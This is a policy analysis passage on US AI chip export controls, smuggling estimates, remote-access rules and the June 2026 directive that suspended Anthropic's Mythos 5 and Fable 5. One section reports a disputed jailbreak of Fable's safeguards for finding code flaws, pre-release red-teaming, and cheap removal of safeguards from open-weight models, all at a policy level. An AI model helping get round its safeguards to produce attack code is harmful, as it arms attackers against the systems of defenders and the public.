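*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips, measured by speed on 8-bit numbers, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power, and the top of the range would be more than half.

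Epoch estimated the flow of smuggled chips to China at both the exporting and receiving ends. For the export estimate, it added up the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press reports, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

The last adjustment, for undetected smuggling, affects the estimate most. If 150,000 of the known chips arrived, and investigators and journalists detect a quarter of all smuggling, as Epoch's central assumption holds, the total is 600,000 chips. The total rises to 1.5 million if they detect a tenth and falls to less than 190,000 if they detect four-fifths. Epoch based its assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

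Epoch's estimate from the Chinese end multiplied the likely number of resellers by the volume each one handles, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median was about 700,000, against 530,000 from the export end. The two results are not fully independent, because both used some of the same press reports. Earlier estimates are also related. Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that had estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and reached a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

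Trade statistics provide a separate check. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), points out that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the product. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is therefore an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's statistics and an import from Taiwan in China's. The gap alone proves little, since the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, the price of an AI server.

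SemiAnalysis concludes from these figures and private data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, that would power roughly 1.2 million H100s. The estimate is well above Epoch's central figure, but it also covers most of 2026, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Customs figures do not identify the chip inside a server, so the estimate depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells and outsiders can't check.

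The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling servers to China. According to Epoch's summary, the indictment accuses him and others of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers through a front company. It specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but also alleges that brokers sent most of the front company's orders there. Grunewald recounts reports that the buyer was a Bangkok firm called OBON. Its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred, so comparing the order with the available power could have revealed a problem.

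Singapore is prosecuting the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia, over an alleged smuggling operation. Epoch links the case to about 10,000 H100s. He has pleaded not guilty. A smaller American case, against Hao Global, concerns 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. It led to a plea deal.

### Buying through subsidiaries abroad

A Chinese company can also set up a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia to buy the chips. The October 2023 rules have required a licence for these sales since taking effect that November, because they treat a buyer as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

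The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 accidentally made this requirement less clear by moving it, for the more powerful class of chips, into a new worldwide licensing system. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, exporters had reason to ask whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

BIS took a year to settle the question publicly. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the requirement still applied everywhere outside the United States. The requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it. However, the guidance let "bona fide" operators of existing data centres keep using and servicing their chips until further notice, provided they otherwise followed the rules.

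The number of chips that Chinese subsidiaries bought that year is unknown. Epoch's estimate leaves them out unless someone later moved them into China, and the leading prosecutions are about physical smuggling. The headquarters test is also weak because a Chinese company can strongly influence a supplier without owning it. For example, Alibaba reportedly lent money to Megaspeed, a data-centre company, and took its Malaysian business as collateral, but Megaspeed remained legally based in Singapore.

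### Renting chips, and the Megaspeed case

Renting computing power abroad avoided the controls because no hardware had to enter China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to January 2009, when cloud computing was new. BIS concluded then that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. A Singaporean company could therefore buy Nvidia servers, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese developer that could not legally have imported them.

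Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that large Malaysian data centres had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the American government mostly chose this arrangement, and for good reasons. One advantage of renting out chips is that the provider can end the rental. But a rented chip trains a model just as well as an owned one, and the developer keeps the model afterwards.

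There is no good public figure for renting alone. Subtracting Epoch's third from Grunewald's "almost half" would be misleading, because Epoch's estimate leaves rented chips out of China's total and is for an earlier date. Megaspeed's imports give some idea of the scale. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and it rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

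American officials also suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the government's request, it found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said, without giving a number, that it had found "substantially" all the chips at other warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

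The Information, a technology news site, has reported a larger allegation from two people who know a senior Megaspeed executive. They said she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. It is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed bought. If the allegation is true, this one network moved more chips than all the diversion cases in Epoch's database combined, which would support Epoch's assumption that most smuggling goes undetected.

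The case exposed a weakness in enforcement, because the government had relied on Nvidia to inspect one of Nvidia's own large customers. According to Grunewald, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed, and the Justice Department later took over the investigation. In late 2026 the government issued a rule on remote access that companies had long expected.

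### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS (2026) announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This was unusual enough that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked on it in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The government issued the rule without asking for comments first, so companies had to comply while still preparing their objections, which they have until 19 January 2027 to submit.

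BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for some exports, re-exports and transfers of advanced chips. A supplier needs one if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule does not regulate the rental service itself. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't escape the rule by not asking how the chips will be used. BIS will review applications case by case and does not presume refusal.

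"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by dividing one large cluster between two connected buildings.

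The rule also covers later changes of use. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and then rents a large share of them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence for the change, even though the original export was legal. The rule still applies if the chips are installed in a foreign-made server, because the server doesn't qualify for the usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content.

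Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Since the chips have already left the United States, BIS's main leverage is the operator's need for more of them. This should work well against a growing cloud company, but less well against one that has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

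Commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social media service shows each user, are exempt from the rule because it would otherwise affect a great deal of ordinary business. But the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model, so the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will have to find out what customers use them for.

The other main part of the rule requires a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even chips that no Chinese company will use. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says must be done monthly. So an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia, but it still needs a licence if it rents more than 12,000,000 TPP there to Chinese customers.

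Smugglers can respond by using a sixth country. To discourage this, the rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements.

Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks suspended related loans, and that some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business may return once companies obtain licences.

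### How much computing the threshold allows

Each H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so up to 757 of them stay below the threshold. That many chips fit in 95 eight-chip servers, which draw about a megawatt. For the newer B200, the limit is 333 chips.

The table shows the threshold converted back into a speed for 16-bit numbers, along with how much training a cluster of that size could do in 90 days.

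| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 12,000,000 ÷ 16 | 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) operations per second |
| Time | 90 × 24 × 60 × 60 | 7,776,000 seconds |
| Operations at full speed | 7.5 × 10^17 × 7,776,000 | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Operations at 40 per cent use | 5.8 × 10^24 × 0.4 | 2.3 × 10^24 |

Chips never sustain their peak speed for a whole training run, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Forty per cent of peak is realistic, since Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1, its largest open model of 2024. Training entirely with 8-bit numbers at the same rate of use would double the number of operations to about 4.7 × 10^24.

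The leading American developers do not publish how much computing they used to train their current models, so this comparison uses older ones. Training Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 16 times what the threshold cluster can do in 90 days. Outside estimates for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, are around 5 × 10^26, more than 200 times the cluster's 90-day output and over fifty years of work for it. The largest training runs of 2026 were probably bigger.

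The threshold looks less strict when compared with the computing power that efficient Chinese models need. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours on the H800, which computes as fast as the H100. A cluster of 757 H100s provides about 18,000 chip-hours a day, so it could repeat the run in roughly five months. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power without a licence to train a model close to the best of late 2024. It can also adapt an existing model, which takes far less computing power.

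Several small rentals are hard to combine into one large training run because the chips must constantly exchange results, and sites connected closely enough to do that would probably count as linked. Running a finished model is easier to split across sites, since each can hold its own copy and answer its own users. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of ten unconnected operators and serve customers from all of them. According to the news site's summary of SemiAnalysis, Chinese developers may move training to China and keep running models overseas.

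BIS set its threshold much lower than the 26.9 million TPP a year that the Diffusion Rule allowed each buyer in small orders. Faegre Drinker (2025) wrote that such amounts did "not present significant national security risks". That allowance did not extend to Chinese companies, but the difference shows that BIS has halved the size of cluster it considers small. The low threshold leaves little room for frontier training, and it also means that a Chinese company renting a hundred servers for customer service needs a licence.

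### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule covers only chips exported or transferred abroad, which leaves a gap. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This requires no export licence because no chip leaves the country.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would add remote access to the activities covered by the 2018 export control law. BIS could then require a licence for remote access itself, even when the chips are in the United States. The act would also give the November rule a firmer legal basis, since BIS has only partly abandoned its 2009 opinion and a future administration could return to it. The defence bill takes a similar approach with its licences for remote access.

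*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) supports some restrictions but warns that badly designed ones would damage American interests. For example, foreign customers might avoid American cloud companies if they had to prove their ownership before renting a server. Requiring proof only for large rentals would spare most customers, but the higher the threshold, the more room Chinese developers would have to avoid the check by splitting their rentals into smaller ones.

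### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors traditionally check for smuggling by visiting a data centre and comparing serial numbers with sales records. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 investigation which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

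Location verification would use a secret key stored inside the chip instead of the label. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

If a server in Singapore gets a correct reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because light covers 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal has to make a round trip. That rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The owner of a smuggled chip could make it seem farther away by delaying its reply, but could not make it seem closer without extracting its key.

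This method needs no satellite receiver, and recent Nvidia chips already contain suitable keys. In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had built optional location software, starting with its Blackwell chips, but a smuggler would not install it. The Chip Security Act, another part of the defence bill, would make some form of verification a condition of export. The version introduced in May 2025 would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that someone had moved or tampered with a chip.

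Nvidia objects to built-in tracking and shutdown features mainly on security grounds, arguing that any such feature gives hackers something to attack and that a flaw could affect every customer at once. Hackers could indeed use a remote off switch to disable a hospital or a bank. The risk is smaller for a system that only answers location requests, though even that needs software with access to the chip's keys and a regular connection to an outside server.

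The privacy objection to location checks depends on how precise the checks are. A check that places a chip within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore reveals little that the seller doesn't already know from the delivery address. More precise tracking could show a competitor or a foreign government where a company keeps its chips and when it moves them. Some buyers, especially armed forces and intelligence services, also keep their computers disconnected from the internet and would need special arrangements to take part.

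Buyers may suspect that the system reports more than location. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, they mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, although no one had shown that the chip had one. Customers in other countries could have similar doubts and prefer Chinese chips. Huawei currently has too few chips to supply many of these customers, so their doubts will matter more if Chinese production grows.

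Location verification would also miss some smuggling. A chip that never replies might be in China, broken, or in a secure room without a connection, so someone would still have to investigate. Older chips might need a software update that their owners have no reason to install. And verification wouldn't prevent renting, because a chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if a Chinese developer used it all day.

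BIS has very few people for the work that remains. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. If Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were all in eight-chip servers, there would be 17,000 servers to check. An officer who checked one every minute would need 35 eight-hour days for this one customer, not counting travel between sites. Congress has since increased the bureau's budget, but the November rule has also added licence applications from five countries and data centre rental contracts from around the world to its workload.

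Location verification would save much of the time officers spend on inspections by directing them to the chips that fail to respond. Checking rental contracts requires inspectors with different skills, who can read a cloud company's usage records, trace a customer's owners, and tell whether the customer is training a recommender system or a language model. BIS will have to rely on data centres' reports on their own customers for most of this information.

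## Can a government decide who may use a finished model?

Controls on chips and rented data centres make it harder for a rival state to train its own model, but they do not stop it from using one that someone else has trained. To prevent this, a government can try to control transfers of the model's weights, use of the model over a network, and publication of the weights for anyone to download.

| What the government controls | What a foreign user gets | Can anyone take it back? | American rules in December 2026 |
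|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of the weights file | A working copy | No | No list entry, but end-use and end-user rules still apply |
| Use over a network | Answers | Yes, the developer can close the account | Disputed; the government claimed this power in June 2026 |
| Publication of the weights | A working copy, for everyone | No | Generally outside the export regulations |

### The list entry for weights

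The United States began by restricting exports of the model file itself. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its country caps on chips, also put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time, as ECCN 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the entry to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", which in practice meant those trained with more than 10^26 operations.

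About 32,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed would reach the threshold. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 used only a few per cent of the threshold amount and was still close to the best models of late 2024, so the rule would have missed some very capable models that were trained efficiently.

BIS also anticipated that a foreign company's American subsidiary could hire an American cloud provider to train a model and then send the weights abroad, without anyone exporting a chip. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the bureau told cloud providers to treat such a job as a warning sign. The bureau also extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

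No company had to comply with the entry, because the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule before the compliance date. The entry stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when the rule on remote access to chips removed it, as Morrison Foerster notes. A developer still generally needs a licence to send closed weights to a company on the Entity List.

Enforcing the entry would not have affected most foreign users. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that when customers use a model over a network, the weights never leave the developer's servers. Enforcement would have most affected the developer's own foreign engineers, since showing them the weights would count as a deemed export.

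### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the government tried to control the use of AI models directly. Anthropic had recently released Mythos 5, which had strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a toned-down version for the public with safeguards against misuse.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world. "Foreign person" meant anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so the requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

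The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public comment that normally precedes a rule. BIS had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 this way in 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials have regularly used these letters for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but that one covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

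Anthropic could not determine its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, and had no contractual remedy because the law had forced Anthropic to withdraw the models.

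On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable, the public model, was still unavailable. The department withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Foreign customers got Fable back the next day, with tighter safeguards.

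### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a provision of the 2018 export control act that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS impose a licence requirement by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

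The second ground had some factual support. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage in 2025, and the new models were better at hacking. But a regulation about the intelligence services of a few named countries is a strange basis for stopping a Canadian law firm from using the models, and the government did not explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses it feared.

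Both grounds also depend on the claim that giving a foreigner access to a model counts as exporting it. BIS had long held that letting someone use software over a network does not export the software, and its three advisory opinions on the subject were still on its website when the letter went out. Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act evidently thought BIS needed new authority to regulate remote access.

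Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. A Fable user types a question and receives a reply without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

The government could answer that enough of a model's replies do reveal the technology behind it, since a rival can train its own model on them. The essay compares this with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a machine translates into object code that people can hardly read. A skilled engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object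 code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of training on replies should make every chat with a model a release.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, based on the model's replies rather than the model itself. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, and they control some tools for cyberattacks. If a foreign user gets Fable to write working attack code, the reply may be controlled technology, and Anthropic has released it to that user even though the weights stayed in the United States.

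This argument supports a ban on dangerous replies more easily than a ban on the whole model. To justify the broader ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous replies, so that only cutting off every foreigner would work. The letter did not show this. It named the two models but no category of reply, and it did not identify the controlled items that the replies would help someone build. Mayer Brown adds that the regulations use "required", which is narrower than the statute's "necessary". Most of what Fable writes for its users would fail the "required" test because it has nothing to do with any listed item.

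The exemption for published material raises a further difficulty. If using Fable released the model's technology, Anthropic had been releasing it to anyone who opened an account, and under the regulations a subscription open to everyone is one way to publish something. The government could reply that Anthropic's terms restrict what customers may do with the answers, or that a subscriber never obtains the software, but with the second reply it would concede that giving someone access to the model does not release its technology.

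Other statutes don't fit much better. The Treasury already bans providing some cloud services to Russia under an emergency-powers law, but Congress has barred it from using that law to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority, and it also raised the point about informational materials. The government withdrew the directive a week later. Federal courts normally dismiss a case once the challenged order is gone, unless the government seems likely to repeat it. The withdrawal ended the ban without settling whether BIS had the power to impose it, and the bureau could try again with another company.

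Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which BIS would publish the technical limits that concern it under 0Y521, a control-list category for items it has not yet classified permanently. Every developer would then know in advance whether a model needed a licence. Someone would still have to define those limits, and training compute would be a poor measure of what a model can do.

### Did the danger justify the speed?

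The best argument for the directive is that a dangerous model can do harm within hours, while an ordinary rule takes months to make. Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. In his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed "the operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

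Anthropic gave almost the opposite account. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Before the launch, testers from the company, the American and British governments and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. It argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every new release in the industry.

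The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked the model what ordinary defenders would ask. Such requests are hard for any filter to judge, because "find the flaws in this code" is the same request whether the person intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

The public can't judge who was right, because the government never published the demonstration. Both sides also had other motives. Anthropic was defending its newest product. The administration was already fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's blacklisting and reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Its secretary of war celebrated the ban. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another explanation circulating at the time, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version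 with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

Even if Sacks was right about the danger, a rule based on nationality did not fit it, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The directive removed the danger only because Anthropic could not comply with it as written and shut the models down for everyone. In an analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the episode is therefore a disputed safety measure that officials carried out with the wrong tool. On this reading, officials singled out foreigners because export control was the only tool immediately available.

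Security teams had been using the models to find flaws in their own systems, and an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy, argues that the shutdown hurt these defenders, whom the ban was meant to protect. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two days before the letter, Dario Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of models for cyber, biological and other risks. The company objected to the lack of a statutory process with published standards of evidence.

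### Allies look for other suppliers

Other countries were less concerned with the reason for the ban than with the fact that it was possible. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The directive had made no exception for allies. IAPP answered that the models were just as unavailable in America, which may have reassured Europeans about Washington's intentions but did not make their supply more secure.

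James Lewis argues in an essay for CEPA that the ban mainly helped China. He says the government exaggerated both the danger and America's technical lead, since at least four other countries have hacking abilities at or near the American level and China says it has programs that find flaws as Mythos does. He writes that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and that the main alternative is Chinese.

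*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how quickly competitors took advantage of the shutdown. The day after it, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its open-weight GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business in any country could run it on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call these announcements responses to the ban. The advertising certainly was a response, but training a competitive model takes longer than a day or two, so the developers must have built the models earlier for other reasons.

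Their market-share figures need the same caution. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser published this on 1 July, so nearly all the growth came before the directive could have had any effect. OpenRouter's customers can also switch suppliers unusually easily and have good reason to look for low prices. The figures show that customers had a real alternative when Washington cut them off, but don't measure how many left because of it.

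Many governments responded by talking about "sovereign AI", a vague term for AI that a country controls itself. Woodward and Rogoyski divide it into parts and find that most countries can afford only some of them. Almost no country can train frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for this training, and the cost of a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If a country needed three years to afford today's best model, the leading model would by then cost 8 to 43 times as much.

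Running a model is much cheaper than training one. A government can run a downloaded model in its own data centres, keep its data there and decide who uses the system. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this, along with regional cooperation, negotiated guarantees of access to American models, and open-weight models as insurance. They compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, although Europe was an ally and Washington never cut it off.

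The comparison suggests that a promise from Washington would not be enough to stop allies from looking elsewhere. But Europe could build Galileo once and then maintain it, while a national frontier model would be out of date within months. Most allies will probably keep using American models for demanding work and keep a less capable model as a backup. Froman thinks they must choose between models they could lose at any time and domestic or open ones that are slightly less advanced, but for many purposes they can use both. However, a company that builds its products around one model needs time and money to move them to another.

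### Reviews, staged releases and company bans

Ten days before the June letter, President Trump signed a gentler executive order. It set up a voluntary review in which a developer could give the government 30 days to examine a model's cyber abilities before release. The order disclaimed any intention to license models, and officials had until 1 August to work out the details.

The review soon became difficult to refuse. On 26 June, the day of the exemptions for Mythos, a second developer, OpenAI, announced that it had shown its next models to the government. At the government's request, it would first release them only to "a small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had disclosed to officials. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said it expected to make the models more widely available within weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the administration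 extending its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that some leading developers have agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that a developer now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. No law requires this, but officials first asked Anthropic to pause its release, and the letter came after Anthropic declined. Another developer that received the same request could reasonably see it as an order.

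Unlike a ban, a staged release lets banks and power companies use the model to repair their systems before attackers get it. Officials also only have to check a short list of known users, which is far easier than checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of people. But Washington chooses the list, which can leave allies at a disadvantage. In June the approved organisations for Mythos 5 were American, while a British hospital or a Japanese bank faced the same attackers without access to the model.

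China requires developers of AI services for the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and file their models with the country's internet regulator before launch. More than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025. The review also covers political content, so it is a poor example for Washington to follow, but it shows that an industry can move fast under compulsory review.

American developers also turn some customers away on their own initiative. OpenAI cut off programmers in China in 2024. Anthropic already refused customers there, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Because a company is free to choose its customers, it can impose such a ban without asking whether access is an export. It can also close an account as soon as it notices a problem.

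The difficulty is knowing who the customer is. The Chinese group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used ordinary accounts until Anthropic found them. In July 2026 Alibaba prohibited its employees from using Claude Code, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), which suggests that Anthropic's ban had not kept all of them out.

### Weights that anyone can download

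None of these measures works on a model whose weights are already public. The developer cannot cut off users by closing their accounts, and it cannot recall the copies even if a government orders it to. Chinese military researchers, for example, adapted Meta's Llama in breach of its licence.

Publishing weights generally takes them out of the export regulations, and the 2025 entry for weights covered only closed models. The Harvard essay links the exemption for published material to the First Amendment's protection of the free exchange of information. In 2020, however, BIS excluded computer files that are ready to make a gun on a 3D printer from this exemption, so they stay under control even if someone posts them online. BIS could try to write a similar exclusion for the weights of dangerous models. Developers would probably challenge it in court as a restriction on speech, and the government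 would have to argue that a weights file is more like a machine than a book.

The case for such a restriction is that a published model cannot be recalled and that users can remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing them costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Its report, written jointly with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also describes how soon open models can acquire abilities that developers had thought too dangerous to release. In September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack programs without help, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

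The committees' example of actual harm comes from South Korea, where someone broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The reports show that criminals use open models, as Britain's cyber security agency has also observed, but not that the attacker would have failed with an older tool or a stolen account for a closed model.

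The simplest argument against restriction is that no American rule can stop a Chinese company from publishing its models' weights. If Washington banned the release of American weights, businesses and researchers who want a model they can run and modify themselves would use Chinese ones. Open models also keep working if a supplier or government later decides to cut off access, which is why allies now want them. Security researchers can examine open models more thoroughly than closed ones, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company.

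Woodward and Rogoyski recall the American attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s. The government treated strong encryption as a munition, but researchers and programmers spread it through papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Model weights are just as easy to copy but much harder to produce. A capable programmer could write encryption software from a published description, whereas a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so only a few companies could release one and a government would know whom to regulate.

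Withholding an American model protects people only if it is better than the Chinese models already available online. If it is well ahead, withholding it delays the spread of its abilities until another developer catches up and publishes a comparable model. For Mythos Preview the delay was about five months, which is long enough for a large company to repair many of its systems but probably not for a small hospital to replace old software.

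### Chinese models in American companies

The committees published their report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, and it deals mainly with what Americans import. They examined three companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The companies chose the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and the committees found that no American open model competes at the same price and performance.

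Export law does not prevent an American company from downloading Zhipu's model. Zhipu is on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may send it, but downloading the model does not require sending the company anything.

The chairmen compare the situation with Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress received a warning about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They think AI models will be harder to remove because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that don't disclose where it came from.

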